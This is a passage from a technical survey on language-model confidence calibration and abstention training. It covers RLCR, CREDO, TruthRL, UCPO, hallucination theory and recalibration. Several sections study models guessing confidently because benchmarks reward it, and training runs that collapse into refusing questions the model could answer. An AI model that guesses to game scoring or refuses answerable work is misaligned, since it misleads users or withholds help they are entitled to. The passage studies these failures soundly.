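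The separate classifiers are a harder comparison. Each was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to predict from the first model's reasoning and answer whether that answer was right, so this approach takes two large models instead of one. On HotpotQA the classifiers came close to RLCR, with differences in AUROC within the margin of error. On the other datasets RLCR was clearly ahead, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60 for the better classifier. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR's confidence may generalise better because the model reasons about uncertainty, because its confidence must keep adapting as its accuracy improves during training, or because answering and judging share the same internal representations.

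Token probability, at 0.72, ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR did. Its ECE of 0.36 was measured on the raw score, and Platt scaling could reduce that error without changing the ranking. A recalibrated score might therefore have done about as well as RLCR on the kind of question used in training, without any confidence training. The evidence for RLCR is stronger on unfamiliar questions.

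The results also varied widely across the datasets behind these averages. On TriviaQA, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.38 to 0.06. On SimpleQA, where only 12% of its answers were right, the ECE fell from 0.88 to 0.34, while the classifier trained with the Brier score reached 0.06. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR raised the ECE from 0.09 to 0.30. The correctness-only model was about 91% accurate there, so the 85% to 100% confidence it stated for every answer happened to be close to its accuracy. But its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level, compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

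In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the ECE on mathematics tests from 0.26 to 0.10. Both classifiers also reached 0.10, and they ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR matched that ranking only when the model was first trained to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The resulting model sometimes found the right answer to a non-mathematical question but then entered an unrelated number as its final answer. Its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the correctness-only model. Adding one line to the prompt raised it to 49.8%.

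RLCR has produced gains in several models and in more than one laboratory. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.38 when trained with the correctness reward and 0.09 when trained with RLCR. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.36 and 0.23. AUROC rose only to 0.58 for both models. When Li and colleagues repeated RLCR training on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the model's AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.85 on mathematics, from 0.57 to 0.67 on code, and from 0.63 to 0.67 on factual questions.

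### Does reasoning about uncertainty help?

RLCR changes the reward and also has the model write about its doubts, so Damani and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it. On the other datasets, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.39 with the analysis alone, to 0.26 with the new reward alone, and to 0.21 with both. Most of the improvement came from the reward. The analysis helped less, and it more than doubled the length of responses on HotpotQA, from 113 tokens to 249.

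The researchers also tested whether the written analyses contain useful evidence. They trained classifiers of three sizes to predict correctness, some from RLCR's responses with the stated confidence removed and others from responses without any analysis. The analyses helped the two smaller classifiers, but the largest, with 7 billion parameters, did about as well without them. This suggests that the analyses mainly make existing clues in the solution easier to find, rather than add new ones.

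Training the answer and the confidence together also seems to matter. In one variant, Damani and colleagues started from the correctness-only model and applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the stated confidence. This prevented a collapse and kept accuracy at 62.0%. The ECE was a respectable 0.08, but the AUROC was just 0.53. The model had learned roughly how often it was right overall, but very little about which answers were right.

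### The argument against rewarding abstention

Methods such as TruthRL give a model an intermediate reward for declining to answer. Damani and colleagues tested a version with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The model should then answer when its probability of being right, p, is above 0.5, as in Chow's rule with t = 0.5. Since it should answer at both p = 0.55 and p = 0.95, the reward gives it no incentive to learn to distinguish them.

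Their other objection concerns exploration. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model writes. If a model learns early to decline difficult questions, it stops producing the occasional correct solution it could have learned from.

To compare the approaches, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with the abstention reward, then instructed it never to abstain and asked for its confidence.

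| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE | Other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Abstention reward | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54.0% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

These results support the objection about confidence, since the abstention-trained model remained badly calibrated. But learning when to decline improved the ranking from 0.50 to 0.61, even though training had not rewarded the stated confidence. The results give little support to the worry about exploration, because accuracy on HotpotQA was the same as with RLCR. The model was also not allowed to abstain during the test, so the test does not establish which model would make fewer errors if both answered the same share of questions. Damani and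 colleagues consider abstention rewards better suited to teaching a model to decline than to making it more accurate.

### Reading the confidence without sampling it

Some later work keeps RLCR's aim but changes how it rewards confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that methods like RLCR mix learning to report confidence with learning to answer correctly, so that one improves at the expense of the other. Its method, DCPO, rewards the answer and the confidence separately.

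Relying on the confidence a model states limits both its training and the thresholds a developer can set. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to write. A model that nearly always writes 0.9 or more has few chances to learn when 0.3 would have been better. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that stated confidences cluster on a few values even after training with RLCR or DCPO. With RLCR, a developer could choose from only 15 distinct thresholds in mathematics and 12 in code.

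The CREDO method adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. At the point where the model would normally write a number, CREDO divides the probability of the "high" token by the combined probability of the two. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a confidence of 0.75. This value varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can directly calculate how to change them to reduce the squared error. RLCR has to find those changes by trial and error, using the rewards for the confidence numbers it samples.

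CREDO sets the target for each confidence to the average of the answer's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of eight attempts at the question that were right. A right answer to a question with two successes in eight has a target of (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625. CREDO also gives more weight in training to answers whose outcome was far from the confidence, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes.

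Fan and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-8B. One training run on mathematics gave these results:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| Correctness reward, separately trained classifier | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

CREDO did best on all three measures, and its accuracy improved along with its confidence estimates. The classifier in the second row is a small addition to the correctness-only model and had no influence on how that model learned to answer. It also did much better than RLCR and came close to CREDO, which supports scoring answers separately. However, the comparison covers only the domain on which the classifier was trained, and classifiers had also done well against RLCR in their training domain on HotpotQA.

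The results for selective answering were similar. When each system released its most confident 80% of answers in mathematics, 96.2% of CREDO's were right, compared with 91.0% for RLCR and 91.5% for the correctness-only model. In code, the figures were 68.6%, 60.8% and 65.2%. RLCR had a much lower ECE in code than the correctness-only model (0.075 against 0.182), but its released answers were no more accurate at this coverage.

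Without retraining the older models, Fan and colleagues also averaged all the digits each model could have written for its confidence, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the number it wrote. On mathematics, over three training runs, this raised the AUROC of the correctness-only model from 0.775 to 0.864 and that of RLCR from 0.831 to 0.852. The correctness-only model, which had never been rewarded for its confidence, then ranked its answers about as well as RLCR did. At least in this experiment, much of RLCR's apparent gain in ranking came from information that the correctness-only model already had but did not convey in its written number.

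## The case for training a model to abstain

A calibrated confidence score protects only users who see it and act on it, and most users get either an answer or a refusal, without a score. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, attach a confidence of 0 to each answer, and have a calibration error of 0. They suggest that withholding such answers may be better for users who disregard warnings. On this view, developers have to reward declining directly.

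### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

When wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that influence how developers compare models. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies out of ten. Under its rubric, a refusal could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose data, algorithms and models, so the incentive to guess also shapes training.

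The researchers ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the plain questions and then with a note that only correct answers earn credit.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring stated | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, scoring stated | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

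When given the questions alone, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answers more of them correctly, but it also makes nearly four times as many errors. If the prompt makes clear that wrong guesses aren't penalized, GPT-5-mini guesses too and overtakes o4-mini in accuracy.

### Stating the stakes

Penalizing errors is an old idea, but evaluators usually do it without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring rule in the prompt. When the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often will outscore one that rarely abstains under some penalties but not others. When the prompt states the penalty, the best policy is always to follow Chow's rule at the stated threshold t.

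In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe *behavioural calibration*, which requires a model to give the most useful response in which its confidence is at least a threshold t. The model never has to state a probability. Asked for someone's birthday, it might answer "sometime in autumn". An evaluator can check this behaviour by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers.

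*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) turns this check into two conditions. The share of correct answers should be at least t among the questions the model answers, and the share it would have got right should be below t among those it declines. These conditions have the same weakness as ECE, because a system that applies Chow's rule to score A, the constant 0.6, meets both without separating correct answers from wrong ones.

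In their case study, Kalai and colleagues asked whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a simple safeguard. The model writes two answers and abstains if it judges them inconsistent. In February 2026 they tried this with four leading models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each cell shows the mean score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, errors cost 0 | Rule unstated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
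|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring (first column), the safeguard lowers all four models' scores. When the rule is stated, it raises every model's score at both penalties. But the gains in the third column come from a different procedure. When errors carry no penalty, the model never abstains and uses its second attempt to pick the better of two answers.

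The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question. So telling a model the rule doesn't replace training the model to follow it. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely specify a threshold.

### Why a calibrated base model hallucinates

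OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article accompanying the 2025 paper, argues that learning its own limits can be easier for a model than being accurate. A small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out its confidence each time. The example shows that total ignorance is easy to recognise, but a model with partial knowledge has a harder task because it needs the ranking ability to tell the questions it can answer from the rest.

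An earlier theorem might seem to rule out a model that is both calibrated and free of invented facts. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied *base models*, which have learned to predict text and have had no further training. In their theorem, calibration describes the text a model generates, not the confidence it attaches to an answer. Roughly, statements that the model generates with a given probability should occur with that same frequency in natural text. For arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, they proved that with high probability

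hallucination rate ≥ share of training facts seen only once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as possible falsehoods outnumber facts. The proof uses a result, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates how much of the next sample will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, about 20% of those in fresh text will be missing from the training data.

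A calibrated model therefore has to generate unseen birthdays about 20% of the time. Its training data doesn't show which are true, and only one of 365 dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements are false.

Abstention avoids the bound by violating its assumption that the model is calibrated. A model that replies "I don't know" moves that 20% of probability from unseen birthdays to refusals. Its text no longer matches natural frequencies, so the miscalibration term rises by about 20 percentage points and the lower bound falls to zero. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts and to training data that contains "I don't know", and found that adding refusals to the data does not remove the pressure on a base model to hallucinate.

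They also describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a database and a calculator, and declines everything else. This system violates the theorem's form of calibration, yet it could attach a confidence of 1 to every answer it gives and be right every time. The theorem therefore does not rule out a model that abstains and also has calibrated confidence in its answers.

### Teaching refusal with labels and rewards

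Early methods taught refusal by imitation. *R-Tuning* (2024) first tests which training questions a model can answer, then fine-tunes it on labels that reflect the result. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses for comparison a version in which the model answers each training question 256 times, and the label becomes "I don't know" if every answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead use a version with "I am sure" and "I am unsure" labels.

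Collecting these labels is expensive, and they describe the model as it was before training. A model trained to abstain on one kind of question can also abstain too often on others. After R-Tuning on factual questions, Wei and colleagues' model declined 91.3% of grade-school mathematics problems and solved 2.4%, compared with 83.0% solved with prompting alone.

TruthRL instead uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In its training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each question. GRPO calculates each response's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative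 one less likely.

If a group contains one refusal and one wrong answer, a right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. TruthRL gives the refusal 0 and the wrong answer −1. The average is −0.5, so the refusal's normalized advantage is +1 and the wrong answer's is −1.

The reward for abstaining sets the threshold. If an answer is correct with probability p, giving it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This exceeds an abstention reward of a when

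p > (1 + a)/2

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with three values of a and tested it on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The shares of correct answers can be calculated from their other figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
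| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Before training, the model had answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. TruthRL with the neutral reward therefore improved both figures. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with selective answering shows that part of the improvement came from the model learning to answer better.

The differences between rows roughly follow the theory. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 percentage points and reduced correct answers by 6.1 points. If the models otherwise answered alike, about 63% of the newly withheld answers would have been right, which lies between the two break-even values. The step from −0.5 to 0 fits less well, because the same calculation gives only about 13%, while the theory predicts between 25% and 50%.

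Wei and colleagues also tried adding R-Tuning's information to the reward, giving +1 for refusing any question the model had always got wrong before training. Averaged over four benchmarks, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 25.6% to 23.2%. They suspect the labels for these questions went out of date as the model learned.

### Training for every threshold at once

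TruthRL fixes one threshold during training, whereas behavioural calibration requires one model to work at every threshold. Wu and colleagues first tried to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to do this directly. For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated the scoring rule in the prompt, and used the payoffs behind Chow's rule as the reward.

In the preliminary experiments, the model's refusal and error rates hardly changed with t. The model refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, and its accuracy often fell below that of a model trained on correctness alone. At t = 1, where it should answer only if certain, it still made errors.

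They then had the model state a confidence q with each answer and had a program decline whenever q was below the threshold t. To get a reward for q, they rescaled the payoffs and averaged them over all values of t. This gives exactly the RLCR reward, in line with Tan and colleagues' proof. They had set out to train abstention but ended up training confidence and applying the threshold outside the model.

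Wu and colleagues measured the benefit of abstaining by comparing the ratio of right to wrong answers across all thresholds with the ratio when the model answers everything. On BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for their small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. This measure compares each model only with itself, so the small model could still make more errors than GPT-5.

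On SimpleQA, its calibration error was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This fits OpenAI's argument about knowing one's limits, but a model that is usually wrong can also lower its calibration error by assigning low confidence to every answer.

### When training ends in blanket refusal

Abstention training gives developers little control over how often a model answers. Zhang and colleagues found a narrow range of answer rates in TruthRL models with abstention rewards between −1 and 0. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the abstention rate changed by 18 percentage points, though more than half of that change came from raising the reward above 0, which Zhang and colleagues did not try.

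In other experiments, the abstention rate moved towards 0% or 100%. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. Qwen3-8B, which is good at mathematics, abstained on almost none of its mathematics training problems. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved only about 19% of the test problems before training, moved towards abstaining on all of its training problems when the reward for abstaining was 0.5 or more.

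Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how such a collapse can happen even when a model can answer many of the questions. Let a be the probability that the model answers, and v the internal score that determines it through a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The reward pushes v up or down with a force of

a(1 − a) × expected score from answering

Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model, the *KL penalty*, which should pull the model back if it changes too much. This pull contains the same factor, a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. When a model has almost stopped answering, the reward therefore does little to make it resume, and the penalty does little to return it to its original behaviour.

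The collapse also depends on questions sharing the model's parameters. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and that a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4.5 and abstaining scores 0. Answering earns an average of +0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one, or −1.475 overall. Under Chow's rule, the model would answer only the easy half and average +0.225 over all questions. Training instead lowers the shared tendency to answer, which can make the model abstain on the easy questions too. The average reward meanwhile rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. Che and colleagues prove that the collapse would not occur if each question had its own parameter.

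They tested the mechanism on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything loses points. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the hard questions' reward signal, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as quickly but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

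GRPO adds a second problem, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the intended difference in size between the penalty for a wrong answer and the reward for a right one. In a group of eight with one answer and seven refusals, a wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether an error loses 1 point or 9, and a right answer has an advantage of +2.65. When most responses are refusals, training therefore uses a confidence threshold of about 0.5, whatever threshold the developer intended.

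The same arithmetic applies whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome. A lone refusal among seven wrong answers gets +2.65 whether the reward for abstaining is −0.5, 0 or +0.5. The size of that reward matters only in groups that contain all three outcomes: right answers, wrong answers and refusals. This may help explain why changing it had so little effect on Zhang and colleagues' answer rates, although Che and colleagues analysed the drift towards refusing everything.

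Collapse is not certain. Che and colleagues note that TruthRL's penalty of 1 already corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, and that its training data may not make blanket answering a losing strategy. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that accuracy can also improve fast enough to save a run from collapse. In its setup, a safe reply that nobody checks, such as "I don't know", receives a reward of b, and an attempt that passes a check receives r. If attempts pass with probability p, their average reward is p × r, so the safe reply should become dominant when b is larger than that. On grade-school mathematics, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the predicted tipping point is an abstention reward of 0.70 when a correct answer receives 1.

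Because p can rise during training, attempts may come to earn more than the safe reply even if they earn slightly less at first. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic puzzles where an attempt initially earned 95% of the safe reply's reward. In all four runs with real checking, the model first shifted towards the safe reply, then recovered and attempted 68% to 85% of the test puzzles. In all four control runs, which rewarded attempts at random with the same initial average, it settled on the safe reply. Their remedy is to reward attempts generously at first and reduce the reward once accuracy has improved.

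### Repairing the reward

Zeng and colleagues blame the fixed reward for the extremes they observed. They argue that as a model improves, abstaining gets a negative advantage even when caution is reasonable. But by their own formula, this happens exactly when the share of a group's answers that are correct, excluding abstentions, exceeds the abstention reward. This is the ordinary break-even rule, so the negative advantage is intended. Their objection about weak models is stronger, because refusals can dominate training before the model has learned to solve anything.

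Their method, UCPO, calculates the advantages of right and wrong answers without counting refusals. It then gives each refusal the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

γ = [W/(U + W)] × (1 − U) − [R/(R + W)] × U

where R, W and U are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals in the group. With two right answers, four wrong ones and two refusals, γ is +0.42, which encourages refusal. With one right answer, one wrong one and six refusals, γ is −0.34, which discourages it. The formula thus acts as a brake on blanket refusal.

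After UCPO training, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 39% of math test problems and answered 28.5% of the rest correctly, compared with 19.1% before training. Without the adjustable multiplier, it abstained on about 80%. UCPO also discards groups that don't contain both a right and a wrong answer, which removes the questions the model always gets wrong, the clearest cases for abstaining. Because γ depends on how often the model already refuses, it doesn't reflect how bad an error would be for any particular user. Zhang and colleagues found that UCPO had higher risk than selective answering with an accuracy-trained model at the same coverage.

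Che and colleagues propose removing refusal from training. They recommend a reward like RLCR's, but with more weight on correctness than on the Brier penalty, and a confidence threshold applied after training. In their only run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the system answered 98% of the questions with 94% accuracy. The experiments cover only short factual questions and one family of models. The confidence came from a linear probe, so the results do not show whether a model would report its confidence equally well in words.

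## Does recalibration change which answers are withheld?

Recalibration lowers the calibration error, but researchers disagree about whether it also helps a system withhold the right answers, partly because they hold different things fixed. Recalibration often changes which answers the system releases when the confidence threshold is fixed at a number such as 0.75. When coverage is fixed instead, the usual recalibration methods don't change which answers are released, so the risk stays the same.

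### Why an order-preserving map cannot move the curve

Let s be an answer's raw score and f a strictly increasing recalibration map, so that a higher raw score always gets a higher probability. Then for any cut-off k,

s ≥ k exactly when f(s) ≥ f(k)

The answers that score at least k before recalibration are therefore the same ones that score at least f(k) afterwards. A developer can release the same sets of answers with either score. Each set has the same coverage and risk as before, so recalibration changes neither the risk-coverage curve nor the AUROC.

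But a fixed threshold can select a different point on that curve after recalibration. In the example of 1,000 questions, recalibration changes score C's confidences of 0.99 and 0.80 to score B's 0.9 and 0.3.

| Threshold t | Score C | After recalibration (score B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% coverage, 40% risk | 100% coverage, 40% risk |
| 0.75 | 100% coverage, 40% risk | 50% coverage, 10% risk |
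| 0.85 | 50% coverage, 10% risk | 50% coverage, 10% risk |
| 0.95 | 50% coverage, 10% risk | nothing answered |

Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. Recalibration helps a user who applies Chow's rule to the stated number, but not a developer who chooses the coverage or finds the best cut-off from labelled examples, because every cut-off on the corrected score corresponds to some cut-off on the raw one. For the same reason, the CIC method, which searches the observed scores for a cut-off with a certified error rate, releases the same answers with or without prior recalibration.

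Platt scaling preserves the order of confidence scores as long as its slope is positive, which is why the AUROC stayed at 0.779 when Terven and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-14B. If errors tend to have higher scores than correct answers, the fitted slope is negative and the order reverses.

### Ties and temperature

Other recalibration methods do not always preserve the order of answers. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it can give them the same probability. Histogram binning gives every answer in a bin the same probability. Suppose a bin holds 100 answers, and the half with the higher raw scores is right 95% of the time and the other half 75%. After binning, all 100 have a confidence of 0.85. A system that can release only 50 of them has to choose at random, so its expected error rate is 15% instead of 5%. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for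 selective answering for this reason. A developer who keeps the raw scores can use them to break the ties. Binning can also reverse the order of neighbouring bins, because the share of correct answers does not always rise from one bin to the next.

Temperature scaling is a less obvious exception. Dividing the logits by T never changes a question's leading option, but it can change which of two questions has the higher confidence, because confidence is the leading option's probability and depends on every logit. Here are two questions with three options each.

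| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.9, −10 | 0.525 | 0.494 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.576 | 0.391 |

At T = 1, the question with logits (1, 0, 0) ranks higher than the one with logits (2, 1.9, −10), but above a temperature of about 1.3 it ranks lower. At low temperatures, the ranking depends mainly on the gap between the leading option and the runner-up, which is 1 for the first question and 0.1 for the second. At high temperatures, it depends on the average gap between the leading option and all the others, which is 1 for the first question and 6.05 for the second, because of the option at −10. With only two options there is a single gap, so temperature scaling cannot change the order.

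Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because two questions tie only at isolated temperatures. That does not follow, since the two swap whenever the temperature at which they tie is between 1 and the fitted T. Experiments would have to show how often this happens and whether the new order is better.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for telling correct predictions from errors. However, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) found that temperature scaling usually helps. Both studies tested image classifiers.

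The two teams tested largely different methods. Most of those Zhu and colleagues examined change how the network is trained. *Mixup* trains it on blends of two images, and *label smoothing* trains it towards a target slightly below certainty. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% but also lowered the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC to 0.819. Zhu and colleagues found that these methods reduce average confidence partly by making the network underconfident when it is right, so the confidence scores of correct predictions overlap more with those of errors.

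The drop in AUROC varied by method and dataset. *Focal loss*, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, cut the ECE to 1.6% and left the AUROC at 0.907. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, mixup lowered the AUROC by less than 0.01 on three of the networks. These results don't contradict the proof, because retraining produces a different model with different scores.

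The studies do overlap on temperature scaling. Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling slightly worsened the separation of correct predictions from errors when they fitted the temperature T on held-out data. Even choosing T on the test set brought a negligible gain. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports similarly negative results for several other methods applied after training.

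Galil and colleagues tested 523 networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and found that temperature scaling raised the AUROC of most. The networks that gained tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, which corrects underconfidence, while those with a temperature above 1, which corrects overconfidence, tended to lose AUROC. Zhu and colleagues describe modern networks as generally overconfident, so theirs probably received temperatures above 1, where Galil and colleagues also found losses.

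The two questions in the table suggest why the direction of the change in T matters. Lowering T gives more weight to the runner-up, while raising it gives more weight to implausible options. A classifier's mistakes probably come mostly from confusing the leading option with a close rival.

Galil and colleagues also found that the relation between calibration and ranking varied with the set of networks compared. Across all 523 networks, those with a higher AUROC tended to have a lower ECE (a rank correlation of −0.44). Among 28 networks in the XCiT family, the correlation was +0.76, so the networks that ranked better were usually worse calibrated.

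### Giving the map more information

Temperature scaling reorders answers by confidence using only the model's logits. A recalibration map can do more if it also uses information that the confidence score leaves out.

Suppose 300 answers have a score of 0.8. Two hundred are to a type of question the model gets right 95% of the time, and the other hundred are to a type it gets right 50% of the time. The model is right on 240 of the 300, so the score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated. A recalibration map that uses only the score cannot separate the two types, but one that also uses the question type gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.5.

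At t = 0.75, where an error loses 3 points, the original score releases all 300 answers, for a mean payoff of +0.20. The new score releases only the 200 answers of the easier type, which raises the mean payoff to +0.53. The risk at this two-thirds coverage is 5%, compared with 20% if 200 answers were chosen at random from the 300 that the original score ties. The new score therefore changes the risk-coverage curve without retraining the model.

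The score of 0.8 is calibrated overall but not within each question type. *Multicalibration*, a criterion from fairness research, requires calibration within many groups at once. The groups can be defined by question type, or by patterns in the input or the model's internal activations.

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, connect multicalibration to a test that developers can run. Any confidence q implies a forecast of its own Brier score, q(1 − q), which is 0.16 for a confidence of 0.8. A *loss predictor* is a second model that tries to forecast the score more accurately. For a group of answers that are right with probability p, the true average is

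q(1 − q) + (p − q)(1 − 2q)

In the example, this gives 0.07 for the easier type and 0.34 for the harder one, so a loss predictor with access to the question type can beat the forecast of 0.16. Gollakota and colleagues prove more generally that a loss predictor that beats the model's own forecast reveals a group in which the confidence is miscalibrated, and that a large enough miscalibration makes a better loss predictor possible.

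The kind of miscalibration a loss predictor reveals depends on the information it uses. If it has only the confidence, it can find ordinary calibration errors. If it also has the question, it can find errors in groups defined by the question. If it also has the model's internal activations, it works much like a probe. In experiments with several kinds of models, Gollakota and colleagues found that loss predictors gained more where the multicalibration error was larger.

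At q = 0.5, the test cannot detect that the confidence fits particular groups badly, because the factor 1 − 2q is zero. The Brier score is then 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, so there is no variation in the loss to predict. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions that miss errors at different values of q.

Their result also applies to networks with two outputs, one for the prediction and one for the expected loss. After training, either the second output adds little or the first could be improved with information the network already computes. By the same reasoning, if a probe predicts errors better than the model's confidence does, the confidence omits information present in the activations. A loss predictor may also have information the model lacks. A hospital using an outside model to read X-rays could give the loss predictor a doctor's observations or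 the patient's history, which may help predict the model's errors even if the model's confidence makes the best use of the image.

### How much accuracy does poor ranking cost?

Rabanser and Papernot define the *selective-classification gap* as the accuracy a system loses at a given coverage compared with a perfect ranking of the same answers. In the example of 1,000 questions, a perfect ranking reaches 100% accuracy at 50% coverage. Score B reaches 90%, so its gap is 10 percentage points. With score A, answers can only be released at random, so accuracy is 60% and the gap is 40 points.

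They bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

- **Noise in the task.** Some questions have no predictable answer, so even the best possible model makes errors on them.
- **Approximation error.** The model is too limited to give the best answer to some questions.
- **Ranking error.** The system releases answers with a lower chance of being right than others it withholds. At coverage c, this term is the average chance of being right among the best fraction c of the answers, minus the average among those actually released.
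- **Statistical noise.** A finite test set gives an imprecise measurement, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n test questions.
- **Imperfect training and distribution shift.** Training may stop short of the best model of its kind, and the questions may change after training.

An order-preserving map doesn't change the ranking error. If nobody could predict the model's errors better than score B does, B has no ranking error, and ranking accounts for 30 of A's 40 points.

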